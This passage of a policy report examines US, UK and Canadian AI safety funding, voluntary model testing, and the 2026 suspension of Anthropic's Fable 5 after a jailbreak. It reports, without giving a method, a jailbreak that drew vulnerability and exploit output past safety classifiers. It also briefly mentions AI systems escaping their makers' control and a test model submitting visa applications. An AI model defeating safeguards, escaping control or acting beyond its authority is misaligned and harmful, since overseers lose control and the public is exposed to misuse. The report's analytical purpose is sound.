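| All of NIST | 1,157.0 | 1,183.9 | 854.0 | 1,025.2 |

More than half of the proposed cut to NIST's total budget would come from ending a programme for small manufacturers that is unrelated to AI. NIST's laboratories would still lose $115 million, nearly seven times the increase for CAISI. NIST planned to protect its AI work within the smaller budget, but CAISI may well depend on measurement expertise elsewhere in the agency.

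The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* reports that Congress largely preserved core research funding for 2026 after the administration had proposed deep cuts. For 2027, however, House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* puts the House's funding for NIST's laboratories at $119 million below the 2026 level, about the same cut as the administration wanted.

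Senators proposed $1.1 billion for NIST and $8.8 billion for the NSF, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, has no separate figure for CAISI. The committee's version of the bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, so the $28 million remained a request.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

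CAISI exists by executive decision, so an administration could close it without asking Congress. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

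An authorisation allows Congress to spend money on a programme, but the programme receives nothing until Congress passes an appropriation. The $20 million was double what CAISI could receive in 2026 but $8 million less than the administration had requested for 2027. Obernolte called it "insufficient" for the centre's many responsibilities. He proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew what CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the limit on how many technical experts it could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want the question to endanger the bill.

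Both parties evidently supported the idea of CAISI but were less willing to settle its budget. Several other bills the committee approved that day would set up voluntary arrangements, such as for documenting AI models and tracking their flaws.

Obernolte was also preparing a broader bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their draft would put CAISI into law, preempt many state AI laws and add provisions on the safety of frontier models. It would therefore offer both public research capacity and federal safety provisions in place of the preempted state laws. Whether those provisions would be weaker than the state laws would depend on their final wording.

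### CAISI at the end of 2026

By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and was still receiving $10 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put this at about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director appointed in April lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

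CAISI had also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics feared political pressure could lead CAISI to change or soften its findings, while others hoped closeness to the president would bring more money. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns for the use of science in policy, argued for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions.

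More money would not have solved this problem, because CAISI could have received the $100 million that Obernolte proposed and still kept its results from the public. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the office more money and support, so at least one large developer did not regard it as a threat.

### Promises and dollars

The table compares the plan's main research promises with what followed. The last row separates money for using AI in science from money for making AI safe.

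| Promise in the plan | Action by late 2026 | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA programme on interpretability, control and robustness | AI Forge: list of problems published, first round opened, second in preparation | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round |
| Better evaluations, through NIST and CAISI | Money for AI measurement in 2026; CAISI later stopped publishing reports | At least $55 million for NIST's AI work in 2026, including up to $10 million for CAISI; $28 million requested for CAISI in 2027 |
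| Shared computing for researchers | House committee voted 29–0 to put the existing pilot into law | No figure announced with the vote |
| AI-enabled science | White House pledge in July 2026 | $5 billion |

The $5 billion pledge is for scientists who use AI in their own research. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported it from a hearing where the White House's senior science adviser also said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The Action Plan treats AI-enabled science separately from safety research and recommends that the government invest in automated laboratories for fields such as chemistry and biology. Another section covers new methods to make AI more capable, and a government could fund both areas generously without learning how to control a frontier model.

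AI Forge includes research on how to check an AI system's scientific results when they draw on more knowledge than human experts have. This research could help both science and safety. But AI Forge would fund it through its small projects, so it is not a reason to count the $5 billion pledge as safety funding. The pledge is 500 times the most that CAISI could receive for 2026, although the two amounts may cover different lengths of time.

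### Did the plan offer research in place of rules?

The plan does not meet the stated-reason test. It opposes regulation on the grounds that bureaucracy would slow American companies down, and it supports interpretability research on the grounds that the military needs predictable systems. The phrase "at this early stage" could imply that rules should wait for better science, but the plan does not name a research result that would end the wait.

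The result of the counterfactual test differs by rule. Executive Order 14110 was revoked before the plan offered any research. The state laws are a better candidate for substitution, since legislatures had passed some and were working on others. The administration tried to discourage these laws with lawsuits and the loss of federal funds, but neither method involved an offer of safety research. This would count as substitution only if a state dropped a bill because DARPA or CAISI was working on the problem. The Obernolte–Trahan draft could come closer if Congress passed it and a state lost a stronger frontier AI law as a result.

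The link test is the easiest to apply. University teams in AI Forge will demonstrate their results to the programme's governing council, and DARPA hopes that frontier companies will then invest in the same research, but no company has to use a method that works. Regulators may use better evaluations when they apply existing law, but the plan only advises them to explore doing so. If CAISI finds a dangerous weakness in a model, the plan does not oblige the developer to fix it, and the public may not hear of the weakness because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports.

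## Voluntary model testing in the United States

Evaluation comes closer to oversight than other kinds of safety research, because evaluators examine developers' own models, sometimes before the public can use them. In the US, CAISI does much of this work. It tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no power to block a model's release. In 2026 the government nevertheless delayed the general release of one leading model through a White House request, and took another off the market for almost three weeks through an order under export law.

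### From two developers to five

Under President Biden, leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports, according to ABC News. In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave its parent agency, NIST, access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

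These agreements initially ran alongside the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 and remained in place after Trump revoked the order. Voluntary testing therefore began as a supplement to a rule rather than a replacement for one.

After renaming the institute, the Trump administration renegotiated both agreements. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the new terms reflect the administration's priorities. OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reproduces the official announcement, which mentions the AI Action Plan and directives from the commerce secretary. The plan therefore had some influence on what developers agreed to.

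On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with three more companies: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements provide for evaluations before release and for other research (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* adds that CAISI can also assess models after release, and that developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards can hide what a model is able to do, so testing without them measures what someone could obtain after stealing the model or getting past its defences, rather than what an ordinary user could obtain.

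CAISI says it has conducted more than 40 evaluations, a substantial record for a small office. The total does not show how often developers changed a model because of what CAISI found.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Four weeks after the new agreements, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order opens with praise for the administration's removal of regulation, then sets out a procedure for examining the most capable models before release.

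The order requires several agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, meaning their ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The agencies also set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models reach it and are therefore "covered frontier models".

The agencies must also design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to select "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would get the model early. The 30 days come before these partners receive the model, so the government might see it well over a month before the public does.

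The order covers models based only on their cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its operators, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, in the sense of aligning AI systems with human values, to protection against threats such as cyberattacks. It also notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and does not make clear what resources the agencies will have for technical work such as benchmarking.

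CAISI does not appear in the order. The agencies designing the framework must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, but the NSA director does not have to consult anyone from the Commerce Department before designating a model. CAISI, which had completed more than 40 evaluations, therefore had no guaranteed role in deciding which models the government would examine.

The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, permit or "preclearance" for releasing a model. However, the order also leaves intact every power that federal agencies already have by law, and ten days later the Commerce Department used an older law.

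### One test from start to finish

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how government testing works in practice and what can happen when somebody finds a weakness. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI, so the government did not need to negotiate access from the beginning. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic intended Fable 5 for general use and gave it strong safeguards. It offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a few partners who defend computer systems.

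In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Techniques that get past safeguards are called jailbreaks. The most serious type is a universal jailbreak, which makes a model help with a whole class of harmful tasks, and no tester found one. Anthropic said that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually.

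Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers the testers faced, which are smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block requests that look like dangerous cyber work. Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless too. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A jailbreak can therefore get the model to answer a request the classifiers were meant to block, yet give the attacker nothing dangerous. Evaluators have to judge how harmful the answers are as well as count how often the classifiers fail.

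The results went to Anthropic and the government. Anthropic later reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", so the public learned of the verdict from the company being tested.

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the government sent Anthropic a directive under its export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the US and on Anthropic's own staff. It took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models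 for everybody.

Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. It also disputed that Fable 5 had done anything unusual. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. But Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in reaching this conclusion. CAISI could have published an independent comparison, which would have let outsiders judge whether the government had overreacted.

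Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier, which CAISI tested. The classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

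The Commerce Department justified its decision mainly by what Anthropic had promised. According to Cyber Security News (2026), its letter cited commitments to detect and report security risks, to work with the government on how to release current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. The department had also reassessed the risk of diversion, the export-law term for a technology reaching people who should not have it. It reserved the right to reimpose licensing requirements if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed, which gave the commitments legal force that an ordinary voluntary agreement lacks.

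CAISI's tests do not appear to have determined the start or end of this episode. The government had helped test the safeguards before Anthropic released the model. The trigger for the shutdown came from another company, and the department based its letter on promises and its own assessment of diversion.

*Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. It expresses doubt that governments should intervene in releases at all, because officials might favour a few companies, but argues that any intervention should follow a predictable process. The article discloses that one of its contributors serves on Amazon's board.

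### The delay to GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still under export controls, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The administration was still building the framework for testing such models when the offices made the request.

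OpenAI agreed, and about 20 partners took part in the preview, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026). To add customers, OpenAI sent the government a list and received feedback on it, and its executives said they could not share details of how the White House decided (WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). The Commerce Department had cleared the model for wide release by 8 July, after weeks of government testing.

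OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 did not reach "Critical", the company's highest threshold for cyber capabilities. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some components of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI added that such thresholds cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. A cautious government could reasonably have used the same argument to ask for more time.

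No law required OpenAI to wait, and the company called its position voluntary, whereas Anthropic had to obey a legal order (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a competitor. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI may have agreed with the request on its merits, but it would still have had good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

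These events help explain why some observers think the US now requires approval before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes a Senate bill that would require approval for the release of advanced models, and says this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That description fits GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI waited for clearance before a general release, but it fits Fable 5 less well, because Anthropic had already released that model when the government intervened. Neither Congress nor the June order gave officials a general power to approve models.

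A licensing law would usually set out what applicants had to prove, how long a decision could take and how to appeal. OpenAI had no such assurances. It said this kind of process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems, and so should not become the "long-term default". It accepted the restriction because it thought this would be the quickest way to a wide release, and it hoped to help the administration develop a repeatable process.

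### The unpublished framework

The June order gave the agencies until 1 August to design that process. Three days before the deadline, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that a final version was close. It was still unclear how a review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether participation would be truly voluntary.

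The framework was still not public on 13 October. Conner writes that it is therefore unclear, among other things, which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5. If American rules kept such institutes from seeing models before release, models would get fewer independent checks, and CAISI's results would matter more.

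Outsiders could also see less of those results after CAISI halted its public reports. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, and Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, both sent letters expressing concern about the halt. People outside the government cannot learn what CAISI found from informal reports to the White House.

There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A detailed account of a jailbreak could help attackers, and a developer that knew a benchmark's questions could train its model to answer them. CAISI could avoid both problems and still publish which models it tested, what risks it looked for and whether it found a serious problem. ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

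### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing". This led to a non-binding accord, dated 29 September, with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. It does not include Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement in May. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but as of early November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

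On 4 October Trump announced a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. He prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the task force must complete a report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility.

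The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that, among its first decisions, the task force agreed to commission a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Those subjects go well beyond hacking, the focus of the June order. According to a White House account, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

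Emil Michael of the Defense Department, one of the vice chairs, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrections.

That warning resembles a reporting duty, but the task force did not announce a penalty for a company that stays silent. Another vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against businesses that deceive consumers. If a company broke a public promise, the commission might be able to treat the promise as deceptive. This would be an uncertain and indirect way to enforce the accord.

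The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had accepted, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
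- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since journalists can ask each company in January whether it has an auditor. They are less useful for judging safety. A company could hire its auditor on time and wait a year for the findings, because the audit itself has no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a financial reason to stay on good terms with the company.

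None of these dated commitments is a promise to do or fund safety research. A company may well need research to produce its roadmap for technical controls, but it could also meet the deadline by describing work already under way. The commitments Anthropic published on 30 June are more specific about research. The company promised teams to work on the government's priorities, a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research, and help improving the science of evaluation. It offered the government these resources while trying to restore its access to the market.

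### How much of oversight the tests provide

The table applies the function test to federal arrangements in mid-2025, when CAISI got its new name, and in December 2026.

| Function | Mid-2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Access by agreement to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Access by agreement to models from five developers; incident reporting system planned |
| Standard | No agreed point at which the government would act | Classified cyber threshold under the June order, for deciding which models are covered |
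| Power to compel | None under the agreements | None under the agreements, but the Commerce Department has used export controls |
| Consequence for the developer | None for a poor test result | Suspension or delay possible, at officials' discretion |

The government's information has clearly improved, at least in that more developers have agreed to provide it, but the safety standard has improved less. The June order's threshold determines which models are capable enough to examine, not how safe a covered model must be before its developer can release it. A model could exceed the threshold with either excellent or poor safeguards.

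Anthropic complains that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should lead them to act. It has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The current proposal would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. CAISI could use a scale like this to explain its findings, but would need to check the scale independently because the companies drafting it would benefit from a lenient one.

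Export controls gave the government real power, but they are a poor tool for this purpose. They restrict foreigners' access, but an American criminal can misuse a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. Fable 5 went offline for everyone only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer with reliable nationality checks could have obeyed the same order and kept serving everyone in the US, including people who wanted to misuse the model.

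No rule connects the tests to this power. The Commerce Department does not have to act if CAISI finds a serious weakness, and it can act when CAISI has found nothing wrong. The arrangement therefore does better on the function test than it did in 2025 but still fails the link test.

### Is voluntary access faster and franker?

Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that a cooperative developer gives the government more than a law could. They have some evidence that voluntary testing can move quickly. CAISI announced agreements with three major developers on a single day, while Congress is still discussing bills on compulsory testing. Government testers and Anthropic's engineers worked together on Fable 5's new classifier, and the work took less than three weeks.

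Cooperation is also valuable because the testers have few resources of their own. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip, for an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. If an A100 rents for about $1.50 an hour, that search would have cost roughly a tenth of CAISI's annual budget of $10 million. Anthropic's offer of computing power and technical staff therefore matters a great deal to an office this small.

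The argument about frankness is also plausible, because a law can require a company to hand over a model and its test results but cannot easily make an engineer mention a problem that officials have not thought to ask about. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies taking part in the June order's framework may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and internal tests. A company that expected a penalty might answer those questions as narrowly as it legally could.

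But this advantage depends on keeping the tester separate from the enforcer, and the events of June weakened that separation. CAISI belongs to the same department that imposed the export controls, so a developer that tells CAISI about a weakness must now consider whether the department will use the information to suspend its product. Without published rules on how officials may use test results, developers could become much less frank with CAISI, and voluntary access would still be less reliable than access required by law.

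Anthropic's record supports both sides. It had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years before the export controls, which suggests that companies will cooperate without being forced. But pressure evidently made it willing to offer more, since it announced its most extensive commitments on the day the controls ended, and the department treated such commitments as a reason to end the controls.

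Voluntary testing also covers only the developers that choose to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short. Developers with weak safeguards have more reason to decline, so the tests could miss the models that most need them. A law could require every frontier developer to provide basic access and still leave companies free to offer staff, computing power and early warnings as well.

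The two developers most affected in June both wanted to change the arrangement. OpenAI asked for a repeatable process. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models under a transparent statutory process that applied the same rules to every frontier developer.

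## Governments that funded safety institutes without passing frontier AI laws

The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia each proposed binding rules that would have covered the most capable AI models. Each also set up a safety institute, then dropped or postponed the rules. They are better cases for testing whether funding took the place of binding rules than the Paris summit, where no rule was under consideration. Japan passed an AI law without penalties, and India decided that it did not need an AI law.

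### The United Kingdom's promised bill

Britain's Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the aim in that month's King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, but did not list an AI bill.

UK ministers at first agreed that they needed a law. *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, summarises a reply to MPs from when the AI Security Institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. The government promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models and to give the institute a statutory basis. The rules would have complemented the institute's research.

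No bill followed. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they now wanted a broader bill, which would also cover copyright and take longer. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, had no separate AI bill either, as Jones (2026) noted in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*. The speech included 37 bills, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). One of them would make it easier to relax existing rules temporarily so that businesses can test new AI products.

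Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and abolished the technology department, which scattered responsibility for technology across the government (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). In September ministers admitted that they still had not reassigned parts of the old department (Koopman, 2026, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*). The upheaval probably made it harder to draft a bill, but the bill was already missing from the government's programme two months before Burnham took office.

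Two parliamentary committees then asked for legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a new law and a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. The committee's full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes existing law as "patchy and confused". The report deals mainly with discrimination, privacy and redress, so a government could adopt much of it without regulating how companies develop frontier models.

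The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by MPs from three parties, deals more directly with frontier AI and lists ten gaps in British law. For example, public bodies have no statutory right to examine a model and no power to restrict or halt its deployment. Developers do not have to report incidents or produce evidence of safety before releasing a model. The committee also wants developers to have a general duty to prevent harm.

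### What the AI Security Institute can do

The AI Security Institute is one of the largest bodies of its kind. It has about £80 million a year, according to figures from the head of the Secret Intelligence Service in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). It has more than 100 technical staff, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament by the AI minister (Narayan, 2026). By April 2026 it had tested over 30 models (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

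In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute and narrowed its work to risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. He said it would not deal with bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. The institute had no powers over developers when it was renamed.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) consider the institute highly effective. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and note that several other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. But they point out that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this.

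That goodwill has been in doubt since before the 2024 election, when the Commons science committee was concerned about reports that the institute could not get some models for testing before release, despite the promises made at Bletchley. Computer Weekly reported that the committee's chairman wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

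In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official said that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, apparently without the institute's usual tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

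The Trump administration reversed its request in October (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Narayan told Parliament that officials had worked closely with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's access, and that its scientists were now testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Diplomacy worked, but if it had failed, the institute would have had no legal right to access the models.

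A British statute would have let a company that wanted to cooperate point to a legal duty, and the White House would have had to ask it to break an ally's law. The statute would not have settled the matter completely, because the companies would still have faced a contrary request from their own government in Washington and might well have given it priority.

### The Alignment Project

The institute also pays outside researchers. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on AI alignment and control. The fund began with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million, along with computing time from Amazon Web Services. The first partners included Anthropic, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

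The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft joined. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The first round of grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. Applicants could propose work on subjects ranging from interpretability to game theory and computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for a computer. Complexity theory is relevant because supervisors may one day have to check work they could not have done themselves, and mathematicians have long studied when checking an answer is easier than finding it.

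This programme is safety research in the full sense, and it is larger and broader than the first round of DARPA's AI Forge. As with other research grants, nobody has to use the results, although developers that help pay for the research have some reason to read them.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should avoid becoming a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and funding research could spread them too thinly. However, it already funds research through the Alignment Project. This affects oversight, since assessing grant applications leaves its experts less time to test models.

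The November 2026 budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The government gave one figure for all these purposes, most of which involve defending public services, so it would be wrong to count the whole sum as safety research.

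### The reasons British ministers have given

British ministers have given several reasons for the lack of a bill. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government would give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by the regulators of each sector. This makes sense for software that reads X-rays or assesses loans, because a medical or financial regulator knows the field. The argument is weak for frontier models, which a company may train in California and sell to every sector at once. By saying "most", Clark also left room for an exception, and the government was still saying that month that it intended to legislate.

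The clearest argument for putting research first came in February 2026, when the minister Kanishka Narayan gave evidence to the human rights committee (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He argued that the government should build up its capability through the AI Security Institute and then regulate quickly. This meets the stated-reason test because a minister cited the institute as a reason to legislate later.

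In the autumn, Narayan told the chairman of the business committee in a letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). At the Labour conference a few days later, he argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, because it lacked the data centres and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He said he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

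Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put Narayan's claim to lawyers. John Buyers of the firm CMS thought Narayan was overstating the position. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without a licence, but that is different from a ban. Copyright law also does little about training abroad. In its case against Stability AI, Getty Images abandoned its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

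On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 countries to agree in November 2027, with four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that benefits the public. Asked about an AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he accepted governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit, and that a bill still had no timetable.

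A few days later the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, Blaise Metreweli, called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release, as happens with aircraft and medicines. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory testing the next day. He told the BBC it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He argued that most frontier AI comes from the US and China, and that a British law might leave the country without the technology it needs to defend itself. He also said Britain relies on oversight by sector (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*).

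Metreweli proposed testing models before their release. Britain could require this of any company that wants to sell there, even though Reynolds is right that a British law could not slow AI development in California or Beijing. There is a real risk that a company would leave or delay its British launch, depending on how much compliance would cost. But developers already have to meet requirements in the EU and California, so they would have little reason to give up the British market if a British law required mainly the same documents and tests.

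Britain has meanwhile collected more promises from AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among those that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles in early December, two months after a meeting with King Charles in Scotland. A charity that organises discussions between Britain and the US drafted the principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

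### Canada

Canada had got further with legislation than Britain. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and would have let the industry minister order a company to withdraw such a system if it posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Fines for the most serious offences could have reached C$25 million or 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. In late 2023 the minister proposed amendments to extend the act to general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

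Canada's AI package of April 2024 funded both the research and the rules. Most of the C$2.4 billion was for computing, but it included C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute and C$5.1 million for the office of a commissioner who would enforce the Act. The institute was launched that November. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and the National Research Council each run some of its research.

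On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister, and the parliamentary session ended the same day. Every unfinished bill lapsed, including the AI bill, which was still in committee after two and a half years. Critics had complained that it left too many important definitions to later regulations. Its slow progress made it vulnerable to an event unrelated to AI, and nobody had given up the bill in exchange for the safety institute.

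The new government chose not to revive the Act. Trudeau's party won the April 2025 election under Mark Carney, who appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister. In June, Solomon said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI, and did not plan to bring the Act back whole. He argued that it was hard for Canada to regulate when the US and China did not want to accept constraints. He still promised to protect people's data and privacy. He did not give the institute's research as a reason to wait.

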